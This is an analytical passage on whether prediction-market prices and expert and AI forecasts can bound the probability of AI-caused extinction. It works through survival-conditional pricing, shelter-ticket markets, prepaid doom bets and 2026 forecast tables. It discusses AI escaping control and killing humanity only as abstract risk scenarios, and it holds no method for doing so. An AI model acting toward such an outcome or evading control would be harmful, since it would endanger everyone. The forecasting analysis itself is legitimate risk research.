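If extinction requires both events, the ceiling on its probability rises from 0.30 to 0.38, the top of the range for B. The range for A matters only if its top falls below 0.38, so better evidence about general AI would lower the ceiling only if it was very surprising. A better estimate of B would lower it directly. If extinction requires only one of the two events, the tops of the ranges add up to 1.08, which is more than 1, so they set no ceiling.

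The ceiling of 0.38 is a judgement. It allows for traders earning about 2.7 percentage points a year more elsewhere than on the exchange over nine years. If the exchange paid no interest and traders could earn 4% elsewhere, the ceiling would be 0.43. The allowances can compound, so if B also cost 33 cents to buy, the ceiling would be 0.47. Under Manski's assumptions, it would be 0.51. All these figures assume that traders expect to be alive to collect.

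Ranges can also make contradictory prices usable. With A fixed at 0.60 and B at 0.30, a price of 60 cents for B given A made the programme infeasible. With the ranges, the same price is possible, but only if A is between 0.50 and about 0.63 and B is between 0.30 and 0.38. The conditional price narrows the ranges for both events, but the ceiling on extinction stays at 0.38.

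## When nobody is left to be paid

These ranges all assume that traders expect to be alive when their contracts settle. A trader who thinks AI might kill everyone before then has a reason to ignore outcomes in which she is dead, because no bet can make her richer in them. If enough traders reason this way, a precursor's price can be far below its probability, and a ceiling on extinction based on that price will be too low.

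### A price conditional on survival

A writer on an internet forum illustrated the effect with a die. A contract pays a dollar if the die lands on 4, 5 or 6, so it would normally be worth 50 cents. But if the die lands on 1, the bet is off and the buyer gets her money back. If she pays $p$, she receives a dollar with probability 1/2, her own $p$ with probability 1/6, and nothing with probability 1/3. She breaks even when

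$$p=\tfrac12+\tfrac16\,p,$$

which gives a price of 0.60. This is the probability of a 4, 5 or 6 given that the die does not land on 1.

Extinction before settlement works like the 1 on the die, since a dead trader has no use for the money whichever side she took. If the contract is on M and extinction would come before settlement, she breaks even at

$$\pi=\frac{P(M\text{ and not }X)}{1-P(X)}=P(M\mid\text{not }X).$$

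This is the price conditional on survival. Events that make extinction more likely trade below their probability, and events that make it less likely trade above. (Extinction is not quite a refund, because a trader can't spend her stake while she waits. The forum writer suggests borrowing it, so that the repayment also falls due after the end. The problem doesn't arise for someone who would have left the money in savings anyway.)

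Arbitrage cannot correct this. The same trader values No at P(not M | not X), so her values for Yes and No still add up to a dollar. Probabilities conditional on survival obey the same three rules as any others, so a set of prices can be coherent even if every price leaves out the outcomes in which everyone dies.

### How the ceiling vanishes

The probability of a necessary precursor M is still a ceiling on P(X), but the price is no longer P(M). M happens in every outcome with extinction, and in a fraction π of the others, so

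$$P(M)=P(X)+\pi\,\bigl(1-P(X)\bigr)=\pi+(1-\pi)\,P(X).$$

For any P(X) below 1, some value of P(M) satisfies this equation. Suppose M trades at 5 cents and someone puts the probability of extinction at 0.50. The price would contradict her estimate if it were the unconditional probability of M. But if it is the probability of M conditional on survival, then P(M) is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.525, which is consistent with her estimate.

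| Outcome | Probability | Probability given survival |
|---|---|---|
| M, then extinction | 0.50 | – |
| M, no extinction | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Neither | 0.475 | 0.95 |

More contracts don't help if they all settle too late. With A at 0.60, B at 0.30 and B given A at 0.40, the probability of extinction could be at most 0.24 if extinction required both events. But the same prices can also fit a probability of 0.50. We can take the assignment that gives extinction zero probability, halve every entry, and give the remaining 0.50 to "A, B and extinction". If we count only the outcomes with survivors, the three prices are unchanged. The hedging portfolio still costs 24 cents and on paper still pays a dollar if extinction happens, but nobody would be alive to pay or collect it.

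In principle, the equation could measure the risk. If a reliable source put the probability of M at 0.08 and M traded at 5 cents, P(X) would be 0.03 / 0.95, or about 0.032. But the spread between buying and selling prices, or a few years' lost interest, can easily produce a three-cent gap, so it is poor evidence of what traders think about extinction.

### Contracts that settle first

The ceiling disappears completely only if extinction always comes before settlement. A contract on an early milestone might pay its winners years before any catastrophe.

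Suppose a contract on general AI by 2030 trades at an invented 30 cents and settles soon after someone builds such a system. For this calculation, let X mean that a general system which someone builds by 2030 goes on to cause extinction, whether in 2031 or in 2050. Let $e$ be the probability that it does so before the contract settles. The milestone happens in all of those outcomes, and in the rest it has a probability of π, so

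$$P(X)\le P(M)=e+\pi\,(1-e).$$

If $e$ is 0.01, the upper limit is 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.99 = 0.307, which is close to the price. If $e$ is 0.20, the upper limit is 0.44. It remains valid if the probability of extinction from other causes before settlement is added to $e$.

Subtracting $e$ from both sides shows that the probability of extinction *after* settlement is at most π(1 − e). The price gives no information about $e$, the probability of extinction before settlement. No market prices $e$, so the user has to supply it. If extinction can only happen before settlement, P(X) equals $e$ and the inequality holds for every value of $e$.

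The size of $e$ depends partly on the contract's rules. A contract that settles on the day of a press release leaves less time for a disaster than one that settles only after a committee confirms the result. $e$ also depends on how someone thinks extinction would happen. It is small if a general system would need years to build factories and weapons. It is larger if the system could act within weeks, or if its developer kept it secret and the disaster was the first public sign of it.

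The contract also has to settle early enough for winners to enjoy the money. A trader who expects to die three months after being paid may not value the dollar much. If so, outcomes in which traders die that soon after being paid also belong in $e$.

Contracts on mass death do much worse. Among the nested disasters, the contract on the death of at least a tenth of humanity gave the tightest ceiling, at one cent. Those deaths would normally occur during an extinction rather than years before it. Unless people die slowly enough for an exchange to keep working, the contract settles only in futures where the dying stops. A price of one cent is then compatible with a 0.50 probability of extinction and a 0.505 probability that at least a tenth of humanity dies.

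The price may be too low even if nobody expects extinction. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster that kills half of humanity, and a trader thinks she is as likely to die in it as anyone else. If it happens, she has only a 50% chance of surviving to collect on Yes, so Yes is worth about half a cent to her, and less if she doubts that dollars would buy anything afterwards.

A contract on 1,000 deaths is somewhere in between. A smaller accident could settle it long before extinction, in which case the contract's price of 0.40 works like the price of an early milestone. But if AI killed everyone without an earlier accident, the first 1,000 deaths would come moments before the rest. That possibility belongs in $e$, and for anyone who thinks extinction would most likely happen this way, the contract's price puts almost no ceiling on its probability.

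### Whether traders think this way

The effect is small for contracts that settle soon. The forum writer calculated it for a market on whether China would invade Taiwan in 2025. He put the probability that AI would cause extinction that year at 3%, and thought an invasion would cut it to 0.2% by disrupting the supply of advanced chips. With those estimates, the effect raises the value of a 9-cent contract to about 9.3 cents. He concluded that the profits were too small and the estimates too uncertain for the bias to be worth betting on yet, though he expected it to grow as more powerful AI approached.

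For a necessary precursor, the probability exceeds the price π by (1 − π) × P(X), where X is extinction before settlement. This gap can't be larger than P(X), so someone who puts P(X) at 0.001 can ignore it and use the ordinary ceiling. But she already believed the risk was low without the ceiling. The ceiling was supposed to constrain people who put P(X) at 0.50, and they can explain the low price by saying that traders disregard outcomes in which they die.

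They would need nearly all the money in the market to behave that way. Suppose traders have the same beliefs, but a share $s$ of the money belongs to people who bet as if they would be paid whatever happened. In Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, these traders pull the price towards P(M), which is at least P(X). The price is then at least $s$ × P(X), so

$$P(X)\le\frac{\pi}{s}.$$

At a price of 5 cents, the ceiling on the probability is 0.10 if half the money comes from traders who don't think about their own deaths, and 0.50 if only a tenth does. A fairly small group of these traders is therefore enough to restore a weak bound.

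The size of that group is hard to estimate. Many people probably bet on the event in a market's title without thinking about who will be alive to collect. Professional traders have at least heard the argument. Benzinga's *Art Cashin's Lessons* retells a story about Art Cashin, who worked on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis. When a rumour spread that Soviet missiles would land in 11 minutes, he tried to bet on a fall in share prices. His boss later told him he should have bought, because the world never does end, and if it did, "who are you going to settle the trade with?"

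The Cuban missile crisis is the best-studied case of markets facing something close to the end of the world. Burdekin and Siklos (2022), in *Armageddon and the Stock Market*, found that US shares fell sharply on the day after President Kennedy's television address, but less than they had on some days earlier that year. They cite an estimate that shares fell about 7% overall. One explanation they give for the small fall is that markets may be unable to price anything so final. But they also think traders gave a nuclear exchange a very small probability, and polls from around that time suggest the public thought war unlikely too. The small fall doesn't show which explanation is right.

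*No Shock Waves through Wall Street* (Finer 2022) found lower returns for companies headquartered in places that experts and the public considered more likely nuclear targets, so investors took some account of nuclear destruction. But surveys showed that investors generally believed the country could recover from a nuclear war. Even an investor who counts only the futures she survives should avoid a company whose headquarters might be destroyed in one of them. Finer's result is therefore good evidence that traders price survivable disasters, but only weak evidence about extinction.

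Buiter (2022) objected to the idea that investors can ignore such outcomes. He was replying to Peter Berezin, a strategist who put the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war within a year at 10% but still advised clients to stay optimistic about shares, since they could not hedge against it. In the full column, carried by Daily Maverick, Buiter argued that a share is worth the profits it will pay in future, so a possible war that would end all profits makes it worth less now. That is a good objection for shares, which people can sell to spend the money today. It has less force for a choice between Yes and No, because extinction makes both worthless. The risk might put someone off betting at all, but it gives them no reason to prefer one side.

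Forecasting platforms have a similar problem. Metaculus scores forecasters once the answer is known, so a forecaster who cared only about her score would also enter the probability conditional on survival. Expert panelists who are not rewarded for accuracy have no such incentive, so it seems reasonable to read their answers as ordinary probabilities unless they were asked for something else.

### Tickets to a shelter

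To get round this problem, the economist Robin Hanson suggested in *Refuge Markets* that speculators trade the right to a place in a shelter, because they need an asset that keeps its value until as close to the end as possible. His example was a refuge in a mine, with years of food and power, where forty people who knew how to hunt or farm would live with ten technicians and thirty amateurs. Anyone could buy a ticket for one of the amateur places during a given period. Ticket sales would not cover the cost, so the refuge would need a subsidy, justified by the information it produced and the lives it might save.

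Interest rates and general wealth would also affect ticket prices. Hanson's later post *Compare Refuge, Resort* therefore pairs each refuge with a resort of similar comfort that offers little protection. The disaster indicator is the number of resort tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket. He also suggested tickets that are valid only if a government adopts some policy, such as a programme to alter the climate. If a refuge ticket cost fewer resort tickets with the policy than without it, traders would be predicting that the policy makes disaster less likely.

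To turn the indicator into a probability, we need to know how much buyers value survival. Suppose a resort ticket costs \$1,000 and a refuge ticket \$2,000. If buyers would pay \$10 million to be alive in the refuge instead of dead outside it, the extra \$1,000 implies a probability of 0.0001 that the refuge will save them. If life after the disaster is worth only \$1 million to them, the same prices imply 0.001. One of Hanson's readers similarly objected that the ticket depends on the end of the world "plus a lot of other stuff".

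Another reader expected people in power to confiscate the tickets as soon as war looked likely. Hanson replied that prices remain useful as long as there is a substantial chance that the refuge honours its tickets. Such prices can help compare policies, provided that the policy doesn't change that chance. They are less useful for estimating the size of the risk, because a 50% chance of being refused lowers a ticket's price however likely the disaster is.

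Fox adds in *Bets on an Extreme Future* that tickets matter only in futures where shelters can help and people have time to reach them. If AI kills everyone, a refuge ticket doesn't help its holder. Ticket prices therefore reflect disasters short of extinction, which kill many people outside the refuge but spare those inside.

Fox suggests betting on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and presumably know more. Traders could then collect while they were still alive. But if the later bettors also ignore the outcomes in which they die, their prices will be conditional on survival, and the earlier traders will only be predicting those distorted prices.

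### Near misses

Stuart Armstrong argued in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* that a bigger difficulty than the missing payout is that people who underestimate the risk lose nothing until the catastrophe happens, while those who overestimate it and bet accordingly lose money year after year. If the true risk were 1% a year, a trader who treated it as zero would have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a loss. He thought the missing payout mattered less because many catastrophes would leave survivors or take a long time to kill everyone.

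He therefore proposed markets in near misses, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war involving nuclear powers, or accidents in nuclear and biological laboratories. These events are survivable and happen repeatedly, so traders who are too optimistic lose money, as do those who are too pessimistic. Contracts on them can also settle normally, which removes most of the distortion from traders' own deaths.

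We still have to get from the probability of a near miss to the probability of a catastrophe. For meteors, we can do this mostly with geometry. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so a meteor on a random path that passes closer than the Moon has roughly a 1 in 3,600 chance of hitting the Earth, ignoring gravity. We have no comparable way to estimate what fraction of AI escapes would end in extinction. A catastrophe can also happen without an earlier near miss, since the first meteor to come close might hit. So prices on near misses can be accurate and still put no limit on the probability of extinction.

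### Bets paid in advance

People can also bet on extinction directly if the person who expects it receives the money first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid \$100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Yudkowsky will repay \$200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. He wrote that he would have accepted the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he couldn't collect in any case.

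In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet with the same end date. He paid \$250 to Greg Colbourn, who will owe him \$500, again adjusted for inflation. Caplan noted that he would now double his money in less than four years.

These bets imply a probability of extinction if we know what the money could have earned elsewhere. Suppose the borrower repays $k$ dollars for each dollar she receives, and a dollar invested elsewhere would have grown to $g$ dollars after inflation. The lender breaks even when

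$$k\,\bigl(1-P(X)\bigr)=g,\qquad\text{or}\qquad P(X)=1-\frac{g}{k}.$$

He expects to gain on average if he thinks extinction is less likely than that. For the 2017 bet, the break-even probability is about 0.35 if other investments earn 2% a year after inflation, 0.17 if they earn 4%, and zero at 5.5%. This is why Caplan called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. The later bet covers a shorter period, so it depends much less on interest rates, and its break-even probability is above 0.40 at either 2% or 4%.

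The interest rate a borrower accepts in a prepaid bet is hard to interpret as a price of extinction. *Loans are bets on doom* points out that \$100 now for \$200 in ten years is a loan at 7.18% a year with all the interest deferred. A bank can't collect after extinction any more than Caplan can, so someone who expects extinction and only wants money to spend has no reason to pay a person who disagrees with her more than the cheapest lender charges. If such loans were easy to get, prepaid bets would offer ordinary interest rates however worried the borrowers were.

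People who accept worse terms probably have other motives. Yudkowsky wrote in a comment that he had lost two bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and had jokingly decided to exploit Caplan's luck by having him bet on the world's survival. He added that the bet did not necessarily reflect a firm view of the risk. The sums are also small enough for publicity to matter more than the money.

Caplan says he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and he takes this as evidence against the pessimists. But someone who thinks extinction has a probability of 0.50 also sees an even chance that they will survive and owe the debt, and might reasonably prefer not to be bankrupt if that happens.

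The lender also risks not being repaid if the world survives, especially if the borrower has spent the money because she didn't expect to need it. If he puts the chance of default at one in five, his break-even probability for the 2026 terms falls from about 0.42 to 0.27, assuming a 4% return for four years. A post on Econlib (2012), which calls this kind of deal an "uninsurance policy", suggests that someone who receives \$1 might have to promise \$2 after twelve years with collateral, or perhaps \$4 without it. Collateral protects the lender, but a house works better than cash, because the borrower can go on living in the house but can't spend the cash before the end she expects.

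## The bounds computed from forecasts of late 2026

Expert panels and AI forecasters have no winnings to collect after a catastrophe, and by the autumn of 2026 they had given probabilities for disasters much closer to extinction than anything traded on an exchange. Metaculus, Manifold and the real-money markets mostly had forecasts about general AI. By the rule for a necessary precursor, all of these probabilities are upper bounds on the probability that AI causes extinction by the forecast's own deadline (X from here on).

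### General AI and superintelligence

In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters collectively gave the first general AI system a 25% chance of arriving by March 2028 (the lower quartile), 50% by 8 November 2030 (the median) and 75% by October 2036 (the upper quartile). If extinction requires general AI, these percentages are also ceilings on the probability of extinction by each date. Another reading from the same month has a later median, October 2032, which would lower the ceiling for 2030 somewhat.

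The site's question on "weakly general" AI has less demanding criteria. Its median was September 2027 and its upper quartile November 2029 (or, in the other reading, its median was August 2028). Any general system would presumably count as weakly general too, so this question gives a looser upper bound at every date and adds nothing for someone who already accepts the bound from the first question.

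These dates change a lot. In October 2025, the site's forecast for general AI, shown beside a question by Anthony (2020), had a median of June 2033 and an upper quartile of June 2045. By July 2026, the upper quartile had moved almost nine years earlier. Faster progress raises the upper bounds on the probability of extinction, so the bounds are least informative when people are most worried.

Both questions require a public announcement, so their ceilings must allow for secret systems. The criteria for general AI are also narrow in other ways. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the Metaculus question, requires a single unified system that can pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who ask difficult questions. A group of specialised systems wouldn't qualify, nor would a single system that nobody had trained to pass for a human, though either might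 be dangerous.

That Manifold market had 23 traders in April 2026 and showed an expected year of about 2036.4. An expected year is an average, so it tells us very little about the probability of general AI by any particular date. A 98% chance of general AI just before 2035 and a 2% chance of it in 2100 would give almost the same average. The market therefore doesn't rule out a 98% probability of general AI before 2035, so its ceiling on the probability of extinction by then is almost useless.

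A yes/no question is easier to use. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* was at 15% in May 2026, so the probability of extinction before 2028 is at most 15% if extinction requires a publicly announced general system. For superintelligence, Manifold listed 18% before 2030 and 60% before 2035 in April 2025. Those prices are old, and the smaller market quoted in the forum argument about multiplication was at about 40% for 2035. The superintelligence prices limit the probability of extinction only for someone who thinks that nothing weaker than a superintelligence could cause it.

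TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports two real-money prices. In January 2026 Kalshi traders gave OpenAI a 40% chance of achieving general AI by 2030. This is not an upper bound on the probability of extinction, because another developer might build general AI first. Polymarket priced general AI by 2027 at 9%, which is an upper bound for the same period only if the contract pays when anyone builds such a system, rather than when a company announces one.

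### Forecasts of deaths

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel answered questions about AI disasters between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The mildest disaster was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars of damage by 2050. The median probability was 62% among the experts, 70% among superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) and 35% among the general public. Extinction from AI would require such an event, so the experts' median gives a weak upper bound of 62% on the probability of extinction from AI by 2050. The experts also gave even odds that the event, if it happens, will happen by 2035, which suggests an upper bound of roughly 31% for extinction by then.

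Another question was about a much more severe catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths, within five years, of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period. Any complete extinction caused by AI would eventually meet this threshold, even a slow one. If AI made everyone sterile, for example, people would go on dying at the ordinary rate for decades, but everyone alive five years before the last death would be dead by the end of those five years.

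The median expert put the probability of the catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The superforecasters' medians were 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%, according to Insider.gr, a Greek site that carried a Bloomberg column on the survey.

The institute also runs the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the project that Harford discussed, in which AI systems do the forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that AIRO asks four of the most capable language models for a probability and publishes the median. At launch the models were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits its probability with a short rationale, according to the project's page, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

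On 10 September 2026 the models' forecasts gave a probability of 0.01% that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within twelve months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Harford gave less than 5% for 2050 in his column of 23 September. The dashboard updates weekly, so the figure may have fallen in between. The individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Since the median was 6%, the other two forecasts must both have been at least 4.5%.

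AIRO also includes a question about a catastrophe on the same scale from any cause. That question is useful to anyone worried that the AI question, which requires AI to be the "proximate cause", would exclude a plague that a person designed with AI's help.

### The ceilings side by side

| Event | Source | Date | Kind of number | Necessary for extinction as worded? | Ceiling on extinction by AI |
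|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI | Metaculus | July 2026 | Median and quartile dates | Nearly, if extinction requires general AI | 25% by March 2028, 50% by November 2030, 75% by October 2036 |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus | July 2026 | Median and quartile dates | Nearly, if extinction requires at least this | 50% by September 2027, 75% by November 2029 |
| General AI before 2028 | Manifold | May 2026 | Play-money price | Nearly, if extinction requires general AI | 15% by the end of 2027 |
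| Superintelligence | Manifold | April 2025 | Play-money prices | Only if nothing weaker is enough | 18% before 2030, 60% before 2035 |
| OpenAI achieves general AI | Kalshi, in TechBullion | January 2026 | Real-money price | No | None |
| AI kills 50 people or does 100 billion dollars of damage | Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | Experts' median | Yes | 62% by 2050 |
| AI kills a tenth of humanity | Same panel, in Insider.gr | May–June 2026 | Experts' median | Yes | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 |
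| AI kills a tenth of humanity | Same panel, in Insider.gr | May–June 2026 | Superforecasters' median | Yes | 0.1% by 2030, 0.88% by 2050, 2.4% by 2100 |
| AI kills a tenth of humanity | AIRO, from the Forecasting Research Institute | September 2026 | Median of four AI models | Yes, apart from doubts about "proximate cause" | 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050, 12.3% by 2100 |
| Anything kills a tenth of humanity | AIRO, from the Forecasting Research Institute | September 2026 | Median of four AI models | Yes | 1.1% by 2030, 8.5% by 2050, 19% by 2100 |

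Most of the capability forecasts are consistent with a probability of extinction in the tens of percent. The forecasts of mass death lower the upper bound for 2050 to a single-digit percentage. The lower bound is zero in every row.

The experts, the superforecasters and the AI models in the table give different probabilities for nearly the same event, so a linear programme that took all three as exact would have no solution. Someone who takes all three seriously could instead use the range from 0.88% to 6% for 2050, which would make her ceiling 6%. The three may not be independent evidence, because the models search the web and could have found the panel's published answers.

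The experts' median probability of extinction by AI can't exceed their median probability that AI kills a tenth of humanity, because each coherent expert gives extinction no more probability than the smaller catastrophe. This ceiling doesn't apply to individual experts. Half the panel gave the smaller catastrophe a probability of 2% or more for 2050, and some of them could consistently believe that extinction is far likelier than 2%.

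The experts also answered the question assuming slow or rapid progress. With slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, their medians were 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, their medians for the same years were 1%, 5% and 10%.

We can use the law of total probability to check how these fit with the overall figures. Suppose one person adopted all the medians as her own and thought no pace of progress safer than the slow one. If $r$ is her probability of rapid progress, then for 2030, in percentage points,

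$$0.3\ \ge\ 0.08\,(1-r)+1\times r,$$

so $r$ is at most about 0.24. Someone who thinks rapid progress is nearly certain therefore can't use the 2% figure for 2050. She should use a ceiling close to 5%, if she trusts the panel's conditional answers.

### What a low ceiling already assumes

Some of the ceilings are low because the forecasters have already made most of the judgments needed to estimate extinction. Two rows of the table illustrate this. Metaculus gives a 50% probability of general AI by November 2030, and AIRO gives a 0.47% probability of the death of a tenth of humanity by the end of that year. Anyone who accepts both figures must put the probability of that catastrophe, given general AI by November 2030, at most at about 0.0047 / 0.50, or 0.94%.

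The probability of general AI thus lowers the ceiling only from 100% to 50%. The further drop to 0.47% comes from a judgement about whether such a system would then kill a tenth of humanity. That judgement depends on whether developers could control the system, whether it would have the means to kill so many people, how well people would defend themselves, and how much could happen in the short time before the deadline. Nobody trades contracts on most of those questions. The only step left in estimating the probability of extinction is to judge how likely a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is to kill everyone.

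In October 2025, 76 Metaculus forecasters gave a 2% probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. The question was listed beside *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024). The forecast implies that the probability of AI causing extinction before 2100 is at most 2%, but estimating the chance that fewer than 5,000 people survive is almost the same as estimating the chance of extinction, so little is left to estimate.

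A low ceiling is therefore unlikely to change anyone's mind. Someone who puts extinction by 2050 at 20% must already give at least a 20% chance to the death of a tenth of humanity, and will think that AIRO's 6% is wrong. A ceiling based on general AI could surprise her more, since she might not have noticed that her views on extinction implied a view on when general AI would arrive. But that ceiling is usually too high to conflict with her beliefs.

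Low ceilings are also sensitive to a little doubt about the forecast. Suppose a reader gives 90% of her confidence to AIRO's figure for 2050 and the other 10% to a group of pessimists who put the same catastrophe at 50%. Her own probability is

$$0.90\times0.06+0.10\times0.50=0.104,$$

so the ceiling rises from 6% to more than 10%. For general AI by October 2036, giving the same 10% of her confidence to people who consider it certain would raise the ceiling only from 75% to 77.5%.

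### How well these forecasters have done

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI capabilities with eighteen months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. If forecasts of general AI are also too low, the true probabilities are higher than the published ones, and the ceilings in the first few rows should be higher too.

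Someone could be slow to predict what AI systems can do and still be right that those systems won't kill anyone, so the superforecasters' errors about AI progress don't show that their probabilities of mass death, which are lower than the experts', are also wrong. But their excellent record in geopolitics is weak evidence on this question, and their record on AI gives no reason to prefer their figure to the experts'.

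The AI forecasters behind figures like AIRO's have an impressive record on ordinary questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and two others finished in the top five. An analysis by the institute in July suggested that AI systems had matched superforecasters on its own benchmark. But the Cup's questions all settled by September, while AIRO's run to 2050 and 2100. Human forecasters become less accurate over much shorter periods. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the same article, found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were about as reliable as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

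AI forecasters have also had trouble with conditional questions, which take the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they did significantly worse on these when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts its author spoke to thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters on such questions. One of AIRO's figures relies on a conditional forecast. When the models assumed that AI capabilities would grow faster than they expected over the next six months, their probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.67%. The direction of the change is believable, but there is little evidence on whether the models can estimate its size.

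Waiting for outcomes won't soon show which forecast is right. Suppose a reader thinks AIRO's 0.47% probability of catastrophe for 2030 and a pessimist's 10% are equally likely to be right. The probability of no catastrophe is 99.53% under AIRO's forecast and 90% under the pessimist's. If 2030 ends without a catastrophe, the reader's confidence in AIRO's forecast should therefore rise only from 50% to about 52.5%. Researchers can score AIRO's forecasts of smaller disasters sooner, but those scores won't show how often such disasters grow into large ones.

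*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a reissued 2024 essay, argues that probabilities of AI extinction don't come from any validated model or method. It doesn't reject forecasting in general, and one of its two writers advises the institute's expert panel. Still, the objection seems to apply nearly as much to the death of a tenth of humanity as to extinction, since forecasters have to rely on many of the same guesses for both.

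The answers also depend heavily on who is asked. The institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, described in a post that Hadshar wrote jointly with the institute. The median probability that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among experts. In 2026, the corresponding figures were 2.4% and 5%. The ceiling computed from experts' answers has therefore fallen by more than half, but different experts took part, so this needn't mean that anyone became less worried.

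### Views that the forecasts exclude

For all these weaknesses, the forecasts of mass death do rule some opinions out for anyone who accepts them. Harford's column quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who wrote in September 2026 that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans was ">10% within the next decade". The same column gives AIRO's forecast for 2050. The two are incompatible, since extinction by 2036 would mean that a tenth of humanity had died by 2036, and therefore by 2050:

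$$P(\text{extinction by 2036})\le P(\text{a tenth dead by 2036})\le P(\text{a tenth dead by 2050})=0.06.$$

They can't be reconciled by any assumption about how often a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity goes on to kill everyone. Even if it always did, the probability of extinction by 2036 would be at most 6%.

The conflict doesn't depend on the details of AIRO either. The most pessimistic of its four models gave 7.5%. The figure for catastrophes from any cause, which includes those where AI might not count as the proximate cause, is 8.5%, also below 10%. The expert panel's estimates, 2% for 2050 and 5% assuming rapid progress, exclude Hubinger's more clearly.

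He can hold his view consistently by rejecting these forecasts, perhaps because he thinks the forecasters underestimate how soon dangerous systems will arrive or how hard they will be to control. He doesn't need to reject any of the capability forecasts, because Metaculus's 75% for general AI by October 2036 is easily high enough to allow a 10% risk by almost the same date.

The forecasts exclude less over longer periods. Harford also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" but gave no deadline in that quote. If he meant extinction at any time, AIRO's forecasts set no ceiling on his estimate, because they stop at 2100. If he meant extinction by 2100, the ceiling is 12.3%, and he could accept it and keep his 10% estimate only if he thought that a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity had at least an 81% chance of ending in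 extinction.

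## The conditional links that no market prices

Whether Hinton's 10% fits AIRO's forecasts depends on the last link, the probability of extinction given that all the priced precursors have happened. If every precursor on a list is necessary for extinction, $q$ is their joint probability and $r$ is the last link, then

$$P(X)=q\,r.$$

Prices and forecasts limit $q$ but not $r$. In the invented example, the three prices fixed $q$ at 0.24, but $r$ could still be anything from 0 to 1. Anyone who wants a point estimate of P(X) has to get $r$ from somewhere else, and the estimate is proportional to $r$.

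Doubling $q$ has the same effect on P(X) as doubling $r$, but people disagree much more about $r$. When $r$ is small, errors in $q$ also have little effect on P(X). If $q$ is 0.50 and $r$ is 0.02, P(X) is 1%. Raising $q$ by ten percentage points would add 0.2 percentage points to P(X), while raising $r$ by ten would add five.

### Two forecasts for the same ten years

Hubinger put the probability that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The Financial Express article *'AI could kill all humans'* notes that this was his personal view, not Anthropic's, and that he later called the risk from today's models low. Nearly all of that probability must therefore come from futures in which someone builds far more capable systems.

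An AI forecasting system gave a much lower figure. When the *Independent*, a British newspaper, asked it for the probability that AI ends humanity in the next ten years, it gave 0.85%, or about one in 118, according to Felesteen, an Arabic-language news site. The system examined the question from 41 angles, ran 108 searches and drew on about 52 million data points. But there can be no data on how often superhuman AI has led to extinction, so the system's figure depends on a judgement about $r$, as Hubinger's does.

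Suppose both forecasters put the joint probability of the necessary precursors at 0.50 for the decade. Hubinger's $r$ is then above 20% (0.10 / 0.50), and the system's is 1.7% (0.0085 / 0.50). The table shows P(X) for these two values of $r$ and three values of $q$.

| | r = 1.7% | r = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.40 | 0.68% | 8% |
| q = 0.50 | 0.85% | 10% |
| q = 0.70 | 1.19% | 14% |

P(X) increases by a factor of 1.75 from the top row to the bottom, and by a factor of about 12 from the left column to the right. The two forecasters could agree about $r$ only if Hubinger's $q$ were about twelve times the system's. If Hubinger's $q$ were 0.75, the probability Metaculus gave for general AI by October 2036, the system's would have to be about 0.06. That would be an unusually low probability of general AI within ten years, so the two probably disagree mostly about what happens after it arrives.

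How much of the disagreement is about $r$ also depends on which events are listed as precursors. If the list includes the death of a tenth of humanity as well as general AI, $r$ covers only what happens to the other nine tenths. The two forecasters might then agree about $r$ and disagree about $q$ instead.

Other prominent estimates are vaguer about dates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists 10% to 20% from Hinton and up to 20% from Elon Musk. The Forecasting Research Institute cites 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the next few decades. If someone thinks general AI is almost certain over a period that long, her $q$ is close to 1, and her estimate of extinction almost equals her last link.

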